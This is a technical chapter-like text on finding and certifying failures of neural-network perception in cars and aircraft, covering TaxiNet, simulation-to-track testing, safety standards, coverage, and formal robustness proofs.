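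The share of settings in Θ that produce errors is not the failure rate on the road, because a vehicle encounters some settings more often than others. Suppose a classifier fails at 1% of the settings, all of them with a low sun straight ahead. A delivery van that drives west every winter afternoon may spend much of its working day in those settings, while a street sweeper that works at night never encounters them. The harm from an error also depends on what the rest of the vehicle does with the wrong label.

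A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To use a counterexample in a safety case, engineers have to show how the classifier's wrong label affects the vehicle.

### Which errors endanger the vehicle

In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) argue that testers should look for classifier errors that make the whole system violate a requirement. Their example is an automatic emergency brake. A camera photographs the road, a neural network decides whether there is an obstacle, and a controller applies the brakes. The requirement is that the car always stays at least 2 metres from the obstacle, and it sets no condition on the network's labels.

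The search for violations alternates between the vehicle and the network:

1. Analyse the vehicle with a perfect classifier, and call the situations in which it stays safe $U^+$.
2. Analyse it again with a classifier that is always wrong, and call the safe situations $U^-$.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The remainder, $U^+ \setminus U^-$, is the *region of uncertainty*, where safety depends on the classifier.
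4. Search that region for images that the real classifier gets wrong, using semantic manipulations.
5. Check in the model of the whole vehicle whether each error breaks the requirement. If it doesn't, update the region and search again.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. To stay 2 metres clear of a stationary obstacle, it has to start braking 27 metres away (ignoring reaction time). The classifier can't affect whether the car keeps this clearance if the obstacle first comes into view at 15 metres, because the car can't brake in time, or if it stands 5 metres to the side of the car's path, because the car will stay clear of it anyway. The region of uncertainty contains the obstacles in the car's path that come into view at 27 metres or more. Missing one of these at 50 metres does no harm if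 the classifier recognises it by 27 metres.

An error that is harmless in one car may be dangerous in another, or in the same car at a higher speed. At 30 metres per second, the same car has to start braking 58 metres from an obstacle, so the error at 50 metres matters. Which errors count also depends on the requirement. Braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there never violates the 2-metre rule, but it might cause a rear-end collision, so a real safety case would need a second requirement for false alarms.

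Dreossi and colleagues tried the method on Inception-v3 with synthetic road pictures. They moved another vehicle nearer, farther and sideways, and changed the brightness. In one misclassified picture, the vehicle is too far away to be a hazard. In another, it is close and slightly on the wrong side of the road, and only this second error could lead to a violation. The classifier's margin alone isn't enough to distinguish the two errors.

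*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for this kind of search. A tester describes the permitted scenes in Scenic, the language that Kim and colleagues used for their driving scenes. A sampler picks a scene, a simulator runs the vehicle in it, and a monitor scores how close the vehicle came to violating its requirement. The samplers include Halton sequences and cross-entropy sampling, which gradually moves toward the settings that scored worst.

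In one test, a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down car behind them. It was supposed to start changing lanes when its network estimated that the cones were less than 15 metres away. The search could vary the positions of all the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange. The moving car then started changing lanes too late and collided with the broken-down car.

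### TaxiNet: finding out why an aircraft leaves the runway

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. From a single picture taken by a camera on the right wing, its neural network estimates how many metres the plane is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A handwritten controller turns these two numbers into a steering command. Because the network is not a classifier, it has no classification margin to minimise, but a system-level search does not need one.

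In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet with VERIFAI and the X-Plane flight simulator. At first, Boeing didn't tell the university researchers which images it had used for training, so they couldn't aim their tests at known gaps. They varied six parameters.

| Parameter | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Starting distance from the centreline | Up to 8 m on either side |
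| Starting position along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Starting angle | Up to 30° on either side |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None, or 25% to 100% |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |

Boeing's requirement was that the plane always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. A plane that starts 8 metres away violates this immediately, so the researchers gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres, after which it had to stay there until the end of the 30-second run. If $c(t)$ is the distance from the centreline in metres after $t$ seconds, the score for this requirement works out as

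$$\rho = 1.5 - \max_{10 \le t \le 30} |c(t)|.$$

Like a classifier's margin, the score is negative when the system fails. A plane that strays at most 1.1 metres after the tenth second scores 0.4, and one that drifts 4 metres away scores −2.5.

TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of over 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1% of the runs the plane left the runway. VERIFAI had recorded the settings and score of every run in a table. To find out why TaxiNet failed, Fremont and colleagues plotted the score against one parameter at a time.

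TaxiNet did well in the late morning and consistently badly in the early morning, probably because of the dim light. It also failed on one stretch of the runway, where planes that started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres typically ended up some 30 metres off course. The airport map showed a second runway crossing the first at about 1,450 metres, where the simulated pictures lacked the centreline and edge markings.

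The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm the opposite was true. Brightness couldn't explain the afternoon result, since the system did very well at noon. Comparing pictures from different times, the researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Because clouds make the shadow much fainter, they suspected that it was causing the afternoon errors.

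To test this, they fixed the plane's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, using a Halton sequence. They ran the experiment once with shadows on and once with shadows turned off in the simulator. The score fluctuated strongly during the afternoon in the first run, but these fluctuations disappeared in the second.

This is better evidence of a cause than the snow edits in the previous section could provide, because in a simulator the tester can remove the shadows without changing the sun, the runway or the plane. The experiment doesn't separate the plane's shadow from other shadows, but the pictures leave little doubt that the plane's shadow is the one that matters.

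In a second experiment, the researchers tested the controller by rerunning the counterexamples with the plane's true position and angle instead of the network's estimates. The plane met the requirement every time, so the failures came from the network.

The simulated failure rates don't measure how often a real flight would go wrong. The starting positions were spread evenly along the runway, so only about 7.5% of the planes started in the 150-metre stretch around the intersection. A plane that taxis the whole length of the runway passes through that stretch on every trip. It might do better than the test planes if it arrived centred, but its chance of leaving the runway could still be far higher than 9.1%.

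### Retraining TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of the network on the same number of images as the original. They drew the images for the first two versions from all the permitted settings, either at random or with a Halton sequence. The last version had more images from the places where the others did worst.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
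| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random settings | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on Halton settings | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with emphasis on the worst places | 86% | 0.5% |

The retrained network performed consistently throughout the day and under every type of cloud, but the intersection remained a problem for both networks trained on general images. For the last version, the researchers drew half of the training images from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, up from a fifth, and 35% from the first 400 metres, where the network also had trouble. Planes then rarely left the runway at the intersection, but they still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. The final network also did worse on the rest of the runway than the two earlier ones.

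The researchers had chosen those places by looking at a graph, but they also showed that cross-entropy sampling could find them automatically. After about 1,200 runs on the network trained on random settings, the sampler put about 79% of its starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, 16% between 1,200 and 1,400 metres, and 5% in the first 200 metres.

Even the best version of TaxiNet failed in 14% of the runs, which Fremont and colleagues say is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy.

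### Do simulated failures happen on a real road?

Fremont and colleagues argue that a shadow or a runway intersection, unlike pixel-level noise, could easily cause trouble in the real world. That is plausible, but they tested TaxiNet only in the X-Plane simulator. A network might make errors on simulated shadows and still handle real ones well.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, took simulated failures of a self-driving car to a test track. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from Baidu. It had to turn right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The researchers scanned and photographed the track, GoMentum Station in California, and built a copy of it in a simulator. They varied the pedestrian's start time, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation.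 The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre.

About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests violated this requirement. The researchers picked seven tests and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (two tests) | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe, but close to a failure (three tests) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
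| Clearly safe (two tests) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Five of the eight runs of tests that had failed in simulation were unsafe (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of tests that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe (93.3%). Unsafe results were about nine times as common in the tests that had failed in simulation, so the simulator was useful for choosing tests. The percentages are very uncertain, though. If we treat the eight runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% is about 24% to 91%, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because those runs repeat only two tests.

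Individual track results could differ a lot from the simulation. One test had a minimum distance of 5.85 metres in the simulator and 1.94 metres in one of its track runs. In another test, the four track runs had minimum distances from 2.06 to 6.19 metres. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. A simulated failure may therefore be real even if it doesn't recur on the track. Fremont and colleagues also compared the paths of the real and simulated cars and concluded that the simulator wasn't accurate enough to support guarantees about the real vehicle.

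The experiment provides little evidence about cameras because Apollo detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The researchers attributed only one of the six unsafe runs to perception. In that run, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and the run ended in a collision. They attributed four of the other runs to planning and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. A comparable test of TaxiNet would put a real aircraft on a runway on a clear afternoon and record the network's estimates as the shadow crossed the image.

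Track tests take too much labor to replace simulation. About eight people needed half a day to set up one scenario and another half day to complete about 25 runs. A sensible plan is to search in simulation, then rerun a few failures, some near misses and some clear passes on the track. The passes are needed to learn how often the simulator misses a real danger.

### Stating the conditions of use

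A safety case for TaxiNet would have to start by defining where and when the system may operate. Engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*, which might include one airport, dry weather and daylight. Θ should cover all of these conditions, and a counterexample outside them doesn't count against the claim.

For cars, the main standard on this kind of failure is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which deals with hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. Its examples include a system that can't perceive its surroundings correctly and one that isn't robust to different environmental conditions, and it specifically mentions machine learning. The standard calls the circumstances that set off such a hazard *triggering conditions*. "The plane's shadow is visible in the picture" concerns a plane rather than a car,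 but it is the kind of description that would work well for a triggering condition, unlike a list of 150,528 pixel changes. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so a deliberate attack on the vehicle's software belongs in a different part of the safety case.

The standard has separate chapters on known and unknown scenarios. A search for counterexamples turns unknown dangerous scenarios into known ones, and engineers can then do something about them. Retraining is only one option, since the standard also covers restricting the function and handing control back to a person. Applied to TaxiNet, the options might look like this:

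| Failure | Possible response | Evidence needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow in the afternoon | Retrain the network | New runs at all times of day, with shadows on and off |
| Early morning | Permit use only after a certain hour | Tests showing that the system refuses to start earlier |
| Runway intersection | Hand control to the pilot before the intersection | Tests of the handover, including the pilot's reaction time |

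Narrowing the operating conditions is often the quickest way to make a requirement true again. This is honest if the system can recognise when it is outside the new conditions, but nobody could follow a rule such as "not when a shadow causes a misclassification".

### Showing coverage

A tester also has to show that the tests reached all parts of Θ. This is a central issue for aircraft in Europe. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its guidance, asks for test data that cover the whole operational design domain but leaves open how to demonstrate that coverage.

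They propose dividing each parameter's range into bins and forming all combinations. The tester removes the combinations that are physically impossible or provably irrelevant to safety, and then calculates

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{number of remaining combinations with at least one test}}{\text{number of remaining combinations}}.$$

Coverage is sufficient only when this ratio equals 1. Until then, the method lists the missing combinations, and the tester runs new tests to cover them. Stefani and colleagues tried the method on a collision-avoidance system that uses altitudes and speeds instead of images, and removed about 60% of the combinations.

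TaxiNet shows how demanding the criterion is. If we divide the day into half-hours, the runway into 100-metre stretches, the starting offset into 2-metre steps and the starting angle into 10-degree steps, and keep the six cloud types, we get 24 × 20 × 8 × 6 × 6 = 138,240 combinations, even without rain. Four thousand runs could cover at most 3% of them.

To reduce the number, Stefani and colleagues suggest merging related parameters, but they warn that this must not hide differences that matter for safety. They also suggest translating times of day into ranges of brightness where a numerical scale is needed. That would have been a mistake for TaxiNet, because a clear runway is about equally bright at 10 am and 2 pm, but the plane's shadow is in the picture only in the afternoon. Someone who sorted the tests by brightness could have reported full coverage with morning tests alone and missed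 the failure.

Full coverage doesn't mean that the system works. A combination counts as covered once one test falls into it, but the system may have failed that test or may fail at another setting within the same combination. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it.

A search for failures gives poor coverage because it keeps returning to the same places. In the TaxiNet study, cross-entropy sampling eventually put only about 1% of its runs on 70% of the runway. A tester needs one set of tests that spreads out over Θ and another that concentrates on weaknesses, and should report their results separately, because failure rates from the second set would make the system look much worse than it is.

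### Where the standards stand

ISO started drafting the second edition of ISO 21448 on 3 July 2026. The 2022 edition remains in force until the new one replaces it.

A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in cars specifically. It gives principles for building an assurance argument, its term for a safety case, for each project. It does not set detailed requirements for every system because the applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. It includes guidance on virtual and physical testing, monitoring vehicles in use and what to do after retraining. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document that ISO can publish before a full standard is ready. ISO has marked this one for revision, and on 7 October 2026 it registered a project for a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety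 — Part 2*, which will contain general requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists a further project, begun in June 2026, on how to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to actual automotive uses.

The European aviation rules are also unfinished. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, a second proposal planned for 2026 would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a new draft of its technical guidance that covers systems operating with little or no human involvement for the first time, and accepted comments until 12 August. The industry is also writing a standard for developing and certifying aircraft products that contain AI, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft.

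In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking a company that wants approval for an AI system, among other things, whether its evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment. With the TaxiNet study, a company could answer the first question well for one simulated runway. To answer the second, it would also have to estimate how often each condition occurs in service and what happens when a plane strays from the centreline.

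### Does retraining remove the cause or hide it?

Some critics would say that retraining a network on counterexamples may teach it the right answers for those images without removing the weakness that caused the errors. The known failures would then disappear from the test results, so the safety case would improve more than the system does.

In 2018, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia trained a small network to recognise whether there was a cow on the road and connected it to an emergency brake in a driving simulator. The network was right on 95% of the test images, but a search still found positions, orientations and colours of the obstacle that led to a collision. They added misclassified images to the training set and retrained the network. The new versions were about 92% accurate on validation images, and the car still hit the obstacle, though at a lower speed because the network detected it earlier.

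Another of their experiments shows how misleading the old counterexamples can be as a test. They changed the training so that it penalised only confident errors. With one setting, the new network got 89% of the original network's counterexamples right but only 50% of the ordinary test images, which is what random guessing between "cow" and "not cow" would be expected to achieve.

Adding pictures of a failure to the training data can even make a network worse. In another experiment with TaxiNet, Fremont and colleagues took the network they had trained on random settings and continued training it with 20% more images.

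| Extra images | Runs that met the requirement |
|---|---|
| None (before the extra training) | 82% |
| More random settings | 85% |
| Failures found by cross-entropy sampling | 82% |
| The runway intersection only | 73% |

The intersection images made the network worse overall. Jain and colleagues found a similar setback with ResNet-50, which had low accuracy under one attack after being retrained on the results of another.

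The objection doesn't apply equally to every repair. TaxiNet's problems with the time of day and the clouds disappeared in thousands of new runs, so the network can't simply have memorised the old failures. But the new runs used the same simulator, runway and aircraft as the training images, so the network may have learned to ignore only one particular shadow. Repeating the experiment with shadows on and off would show whether they still affect its estimates, and using a plane with differently shaped wings would show whether the repair extends to other shadows. These tests are worth running because Alcorn and colleagues' retrained classifier still failed on new objects.

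At the intersection, the cause may lie outside the network. If the markings are missing from the picture, the network has much less information to work with, and more training on such pictures can't restore it. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position from one picture at a time. A system that also used recent position estimates or another sensor could cross the gap where the line isn't visible. Engineers who look only at the retraining results could easily miss this option.

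These experiments suggest that, for each repair, a safety case should record the version of the network, the settings that made it fail, the suspected cause and the test that supports it. Testers should keep some counterexamples out of the training set for later testing. After retraining, they should search the new network for counterexamples and repeat the tests that the old one passed, because retraining changes weights throughout the network. The version of TaxiNet with the best overall score did worse than its predecessors on most of the runway, which a safety case reporting only the rise from 83% to 86% would have omitted.

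## What can be concluded when the search finds no counterexample

If a search finds no counterexample, either Θ contains none or the search missed one. How far the tester can rule out a miss depends on how the tested settings were chosen and on what else the tester knows about the classifier.

### 3,000 random settings without an error

Suppose a tester draws $n$ settings from Θ independently at random, and the classifier labels every picture correctly. The earlier formula for random sampling then gives an upper bound on the share $p$ of settings that cause errors. At 95% confidence, the bound is the value of $p$ at which a test without errors has only a 5% chance:

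$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n = 3{,}000$, the bound is 0.1%. If the true error rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would find at least one error.

For a camera that takes ten pictures a second, a 0.1% bound on the error rate still allows one error every 100 seconds on average. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires testing three million settings without finding an error. Random testing can also miss a narrow fault. If a classifier fails only in a band 0.02 degrees wide within a 40-degree range of tilt, 3,000 random settings have a 22% chance of missing the band.

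The rate also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from, which may differ from the one in service, as it did for TaxiNet at the runway intersection. The tester can use each sample only once. If one of the 3,000 settings causes an error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. After retraining the network on that error, the tester needs fresh settings to bring the bound back to 3/n, because the network has now learned from the original test.

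The bound doesn't hold for settings that an optimiser produced, because each step depends on the one before and many runs can end at the same local minimum. If a tester starts 30 searches at random settings and looks at 100 pictures in each, that makes 3,000 pictures, but only the 30 starting points are independent random samples, so the bound is 9.5%.

The other 2,970 pictures may well be better evidence than random ones, since the search concentrated on areas where the margin was low. To quantify this, the tester would have to know how often the search finds errors that exist. Tests with planted faults give some idea of that rate. Dunn and colleagues' search revealed a planted reliance on colour saturation in about nine tests out of ten, but a reliance on the direction of a cup's handle in only about one in seven. If such a search finds no counterexample, that is decent evidence against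 the first kind of fault but hardly any against the second.

### How a grid becomes a proof

A grid leaves gaps, but a limit on how fast the margin can change is enough to close them. Suppose the margin changes by at most $L$ per degree, and every angle in the range lies within $h$ degrees of a tested one. Then for any angle θ and its nearest grid point $\theta_i$,

$$m(\theta) \ \ge\ m(\theta_i) - L\,|\theta - \theta_i| \ \ge\ m(\theta_i) - Lh.$$

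If the margin is above $Lh$ at every grid point, it is positive everywhere in between, so the classifier makes no error in the range.

At full brightness, the school bus from the earlier example had margins of 0.9, 1.6, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2 at tilts of −20°, −10°, 0°, 10° and 20°. Every angle in this range is within 5° of a tested one. If $L$ is 0.15 per degree, the threshold is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75. The lowest margin is 0.9, so these five tests prove that the requirement holds for every tilt in the range.

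At 80% brightness the lowest margin is 0.6, so this simple rule fails. A slightly better rule uses the margins at both ends of each gap. If these are $a$ and $b$ and the gap is $w$ degrees wide, the margin inside the gap can't fall below $(a + b - Lw)/2$. The table shows this lower limit for each gap.

| Brightness | −20° to −10° | −10° to 0° | 0° to 10° | 10° to 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
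| 80% | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 40% | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The 80% row now passes too. In the 40% row one gap remains open, which doesn't mean that it contains an error. The tester takes one more picture, at −15°. If the margin there is 0.6, the limits for the two halves are 0.025 and 0.375, and the row is proved. (The 60% row contains a real error at −20°, so no grid can save it.)

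These conclusions hold only for those three brightness levels. Extending them to a bus at 90% brightness would require a second constant that bounds how fast the margin changes with brightness, and a grid over both parameters.

The weak point is $L$, which has to come from a proof about the network. The steepest slope measured between neighbouring pictures in the full-brightness row, 0.07 per degree, can't be used instead, because the grid may have missed a dip. Engstrom and colleagues found errors scattered among correct labels when they rotated ImageNet photographs. For a deep network, the provable value of $L$ tends to be very large. With $L = 20$ per degree and margins of 2, the grid points would have to be 0.2 degrees apart. That would require 201 pictures for the 40-degree range, and about eight million if two further parameters each needed as many. VeriVis needed no $L$, because rounding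 left it with a finite number of distinct pictures and it tested every one.

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early framework for exhaustive checks of this kind. The user supplies a region around the seed image and a set of manipulations, such as scratches or a change of camera angle. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that people would give every image in the region the same label. A decision is safe if none of the manipulations changes the classifier's label inside the region.

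They then cut each manipulation into *minimal* steps. A step is minimal if no finer step within it would reveal another label, so it is enough to check the two ends. Like $L$, minimality rules out a different label between the tested points. Pixel values have a natural smallest step because brightness comes in 256 whole levels. But if each of 150,528 values may go up or down by one level or stay the same, there are $3^{150{,}528}$ possible pictures, far too many to check. Their tool therefore carries the region and the manipulations into the deeper layers of the network and searches there. Given the region and the manipulations, the method is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists, provided the steps really are minimal.

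### Proofs for a moving camera

It is hard to find a useful $L$ for the margin of a deep network, but much easier to find one for the value of a single pixel when the camera moves. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, build on this. Their camera looks at a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway, and turns or shifts slightly. A *homography* relates the two views. It sends the point $(u_0, v_0)$ to

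$$u = \frac{H_{11}u_0 + H_{12}v_0 + H_{13}}{H_{31}u_0 + H_{32}v_0 + H_{33}}, \qquad v = \frac{H_{21}u_0 + H_{22}v_0 + H_{23}}{H_{31}u_0 + H_{32}v_0 + H_{33}},$$

where the nine numbers $H$ follow from the camera's three angles and three coordinates. The division produces perspective, which affine maps can't. For a camera with a focal length of 200 pixels, turning one degree sideways moves the centre of the picture by 3.5 pixels and a point 100 pixels to the side by about 4.4.

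The proof has four steps:

1. For each pixel of the new picture, work out which point of the original it comes from, and blend the pixels around that point. This gives the pixel's value as a curve over the range of movement.
2. Sample the curve and fit straight lines just above and below it. Between samples, the curve may still cross them.
3. Bound the largest possible crossing with the pixel's own $L$, splitting intervals as in the bus example, and shift the lines outward by that amount.
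4. Pass the lines for all pixels to a verifier, which checks whether any picture between them changes the label.

Durand and colleagues tried this on 100 images from each of three standard collections. The table shows the percentage of images for which they proved that the correct label never changes.

| Camera movement | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting sideways, up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
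| Turning up or down, up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Turning left or right, up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |

For digits and turns to the left or right, the figure was 76% at one degree and zero from ten degrees on. The zeros for traffic signs are partly due to limited computing time, since 178 of the checks on signs, including those for camera shifts, timed out.

They also tested a small network that detects whether a runway is visible, to help pilots on approach. Only 16% of the test images passed for camera shifts of 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of one degree. Nobody had trained this network to be robust, but these are tiny movements for an aircraft.

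The network doesn't necessarily fail on the other 84% or 99%. The space between the lines also contains pictures that no camera position would produce, and the proof may have failed because of one of those. At 3.5 pixels per degree, a pixel next to a sharp edge can go from black to white within 0.3 degrees, so the lines around it have to be far apart. A tester could look for a counterexample in an unproved case by rendering the view at the suspicious movement and classifying it, or try to prove the case by verifying the range of movement in parts.

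The formula assumes a flat scene with nothing in front of it. The scene must be flat when the camera moves sideways past a hangar, but not when the camera only turns on the spot.

### Proofs through a generator

Changes such as adding snow or altering a haircut have no such formula, so the usual approach is to join a generator and the classifier into one large network, whose input is the generator's short list of latent numbers, and verify the combined network. Mirman and colleagues (2021) built a verifier of this kind, ApproxLine, for changes learned by a generative model. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) instead attach an encoder to the network and check the requirement in the encoder's latent space. This is very efficient, but as Durand and colleagues point out, it modifies the network, so the proof applies to the modified version.

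Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, apply the idea to a whole vehicle. As a car approaches a stationary obstacle, a network estimates the distance from a camera image and a controller brakes. A generator replaces the camera. The starting distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) are divided into a grid of 10,000 cells. For each cell, the verifier tries to determine whether the car always stops in time, for every image the generator can produce.

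| Replacement for the camera | Verifier | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The second row classifies every cell as safe or unsafe. The earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided, and all but one of those were safe. Most of the 3,464 unsafe cells would be unsafe with any controller. In this model, full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 metres per second squared, so a car that starts 20 metres away at 25 metres per second would need 39 metres to stop. By the same calculation, no controller could make about 32% of the starting conditions safe.

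The complete answer is about the GAN, though, and the GAN's images are poor. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, they score 0.449 against the simulated camera images they stand in for. The colour *world model* in the last row, a different kind of generator, scores 0.823 with only 29,000 parameters. Each of its latent numbers represents a physical quantity, such as the lighting, so an engineer can state which conditions a proof covers. The GAN's input is random noise, and a range of noise values doesn't correspond to any particular weather. All but three of the world model's undecided cells are undecided only because the researchers had not yet analysed them.

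Even for the better generator, Akinwande and colleagues have only measurements of how closely it matches the camera, and no proof. The camera was also simulated.

Their results show a trade-off between the distance estimator's accuracy and how many cells the method can prove safe in a given time. In ten GPU-hours, the method proved 120 cells safe with a simple estimator and 10 with a much larger one that uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers. The larger estimator was more than twice as accurate.

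### When a gyoza becomes a samosa

Some recent methods define the manipulation in words rather than images. Mangal and colleagues (2024) let an engineer write requirements about concepts, for instance that anything the classifier calls a truck should resemble "wheels" more than "ears". They learn a map from the classifier's internal representation to CLIP's and check the requirement in CLIP's representation, so the result depends on how accurate the map is.

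Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, work with CLIP itself as the classifier. CLIP turns a picture into a vector $z$ of length 1 and each class name into a vector $u_c$, and picks the class for which the inner product of the two is largest. To make a gyoza "triangular", Yang and colleagues take the text vectors for an ordinary and a triangular gyoza, which span a plane. They split $z$ into a part within that plane and a part at right angles to it, leave the second part alone and rotate the first by an angle φ. The margin between two classes then has a simple form:

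$$m(\varphi) = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C.$$

With invented values $A = 0.05$, $B = -0.08$ and $C = 0.01$, the margin reaches zero at φ = 38.1°. If the fully triangular version lies at 50°, the label stays the same for the first 76% of the way. Solving the equation for every pair of classes gives all the points where the label can change. The label cannot change between those points, so finding no change here proves that there is none, and the proof takes only a little algebra.

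For one photograph of gyoza, the label stays the same until the vector has moved 0.77 of the way to "triangular", then changes to samosa. This change is an error if the vector still represents a gyoza, only folded into a triangle. The method never produces a picture of the changed food, so nobody can check by looking. But the real photographs nearest the end point are the dataset's samosas, which suggests that "samosa" is the right answer there and that a classifier that kept answering "gyoza" would be wrong.

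The photograph's other two manipulations are easier to judge. Moving the image toward "soft" changes the label to dumplings at 0.63, which is hard to call wrong, since gyoza are dumplings. Moving it toward "on a plate" never changes the label, and it shouldn't. Of the three manipulations, only the plate is one where everyone would agree in advance on whether the label should change. The method certifies where the prediction stays constant, but someone still has to determine where it should stay constant.

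Real pictures may also not follow the path. Yang and colleagues compared the path with sequences of pictures, some generated and some real, and measured how much the two differed in the proportion over which the label holds. For changes of viewpoint in photographs of cars, the average difference was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 31.7 for a straight line between two photographs. For aircraft, the path's average difference was 26.8 points.

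They allow for such mismatches with a budget δ, the largest distance between a picture's vector and the vector of a matching text. The label is safe from the mismatch if

$$m_{c,c'}(\varphi) > \delta\,\lVert u_c - u_{c'}\rVert$$

for every competing class $c'$. The margin on the left is the inner product of a vector of length 1 with $u_c - u_{c'}$, so it can never exceed $\lVert u_c - u_{c'}\rVert$, and the condition is impossible to meet once δ reaches 1. CLIP typically gives a photograph and a fitting caption a similarity of about 0.3, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.2. Taken literally, the condition then certifies nothing. Yang and colleagues chose values of δ for their tests instead of measuring it, and they leave correcting the gap between pictures and text for later work.

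### Smoothing along the directions in which faces vary

*Randomized smoothing* replaces a classifier with a vote. The tester adds random noise to the image many times, the network labels each noisy copy, and the most frequent label wins. If the image moves a little, the noisy copies hardly change as a group, so the vote can't flip at once. When noise of strength σ gives the winning label a share of at least $p$, every image within the distance

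$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

gets the same label from the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The share $p$ comes from the same calculation as the 3/n bound. Niazi and colleagues use 100 noisy copies per image and require 99.9% confidence. If all 100 votes agree, $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/100} = 0.933$, and $r$ is 1.5σ. A finite sample can guarantee the vote's result for infinitely many images because the vote shares can only change gradually. The underlying network may still make errors inside the region.

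Ordinary smoothing adds equal noise in all directions. Randomized Manifold Smoothing shapes the noise to match a scale of distance based on the 500 nearest training images, as described earlier, and adds none in directions in which those images don't vary. In one test, the task was to tell whether the person in a CelebA portrait was smiling. At σ = 0.5, Randomized Manifold Smoothing gave a correct and certified answer for 92 of 100 test images, compared with 45 for ordinary smoothing.

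The gap is smaller than it looks. Ordinary noise at this setting is more than six times as large overall. With that noise, the vote is "not smiling" for nearly everyone, which is correct for 45 of the 100 people. Another experiment separates the effects.

| Noise at σ = 0.5 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 45% |
| Equal in all directions, reduced to the size of the new method's noise | 80% |
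| Same size, equal in the 500 directions, none elsewhere | 89% |
| Same size, scaled to the variation in each direction | 91% |

Most of the improvement comes from using less noise. Restricting the directions adds nine images out of 100, and scaling the noise adds two.

The two methods also certify regions of different shapes. The portraits have 150,528 pixel values, but the new region extends in at most 500 directions, a third of one percent of the total, and has no thickness in the others. Changing a single pixel almost certainly produces an image outside the region, and so does the sensor noise in another photograph of the same face. Strictly speaking, the guarantee therefore covers practically no pictures that a camera will take.

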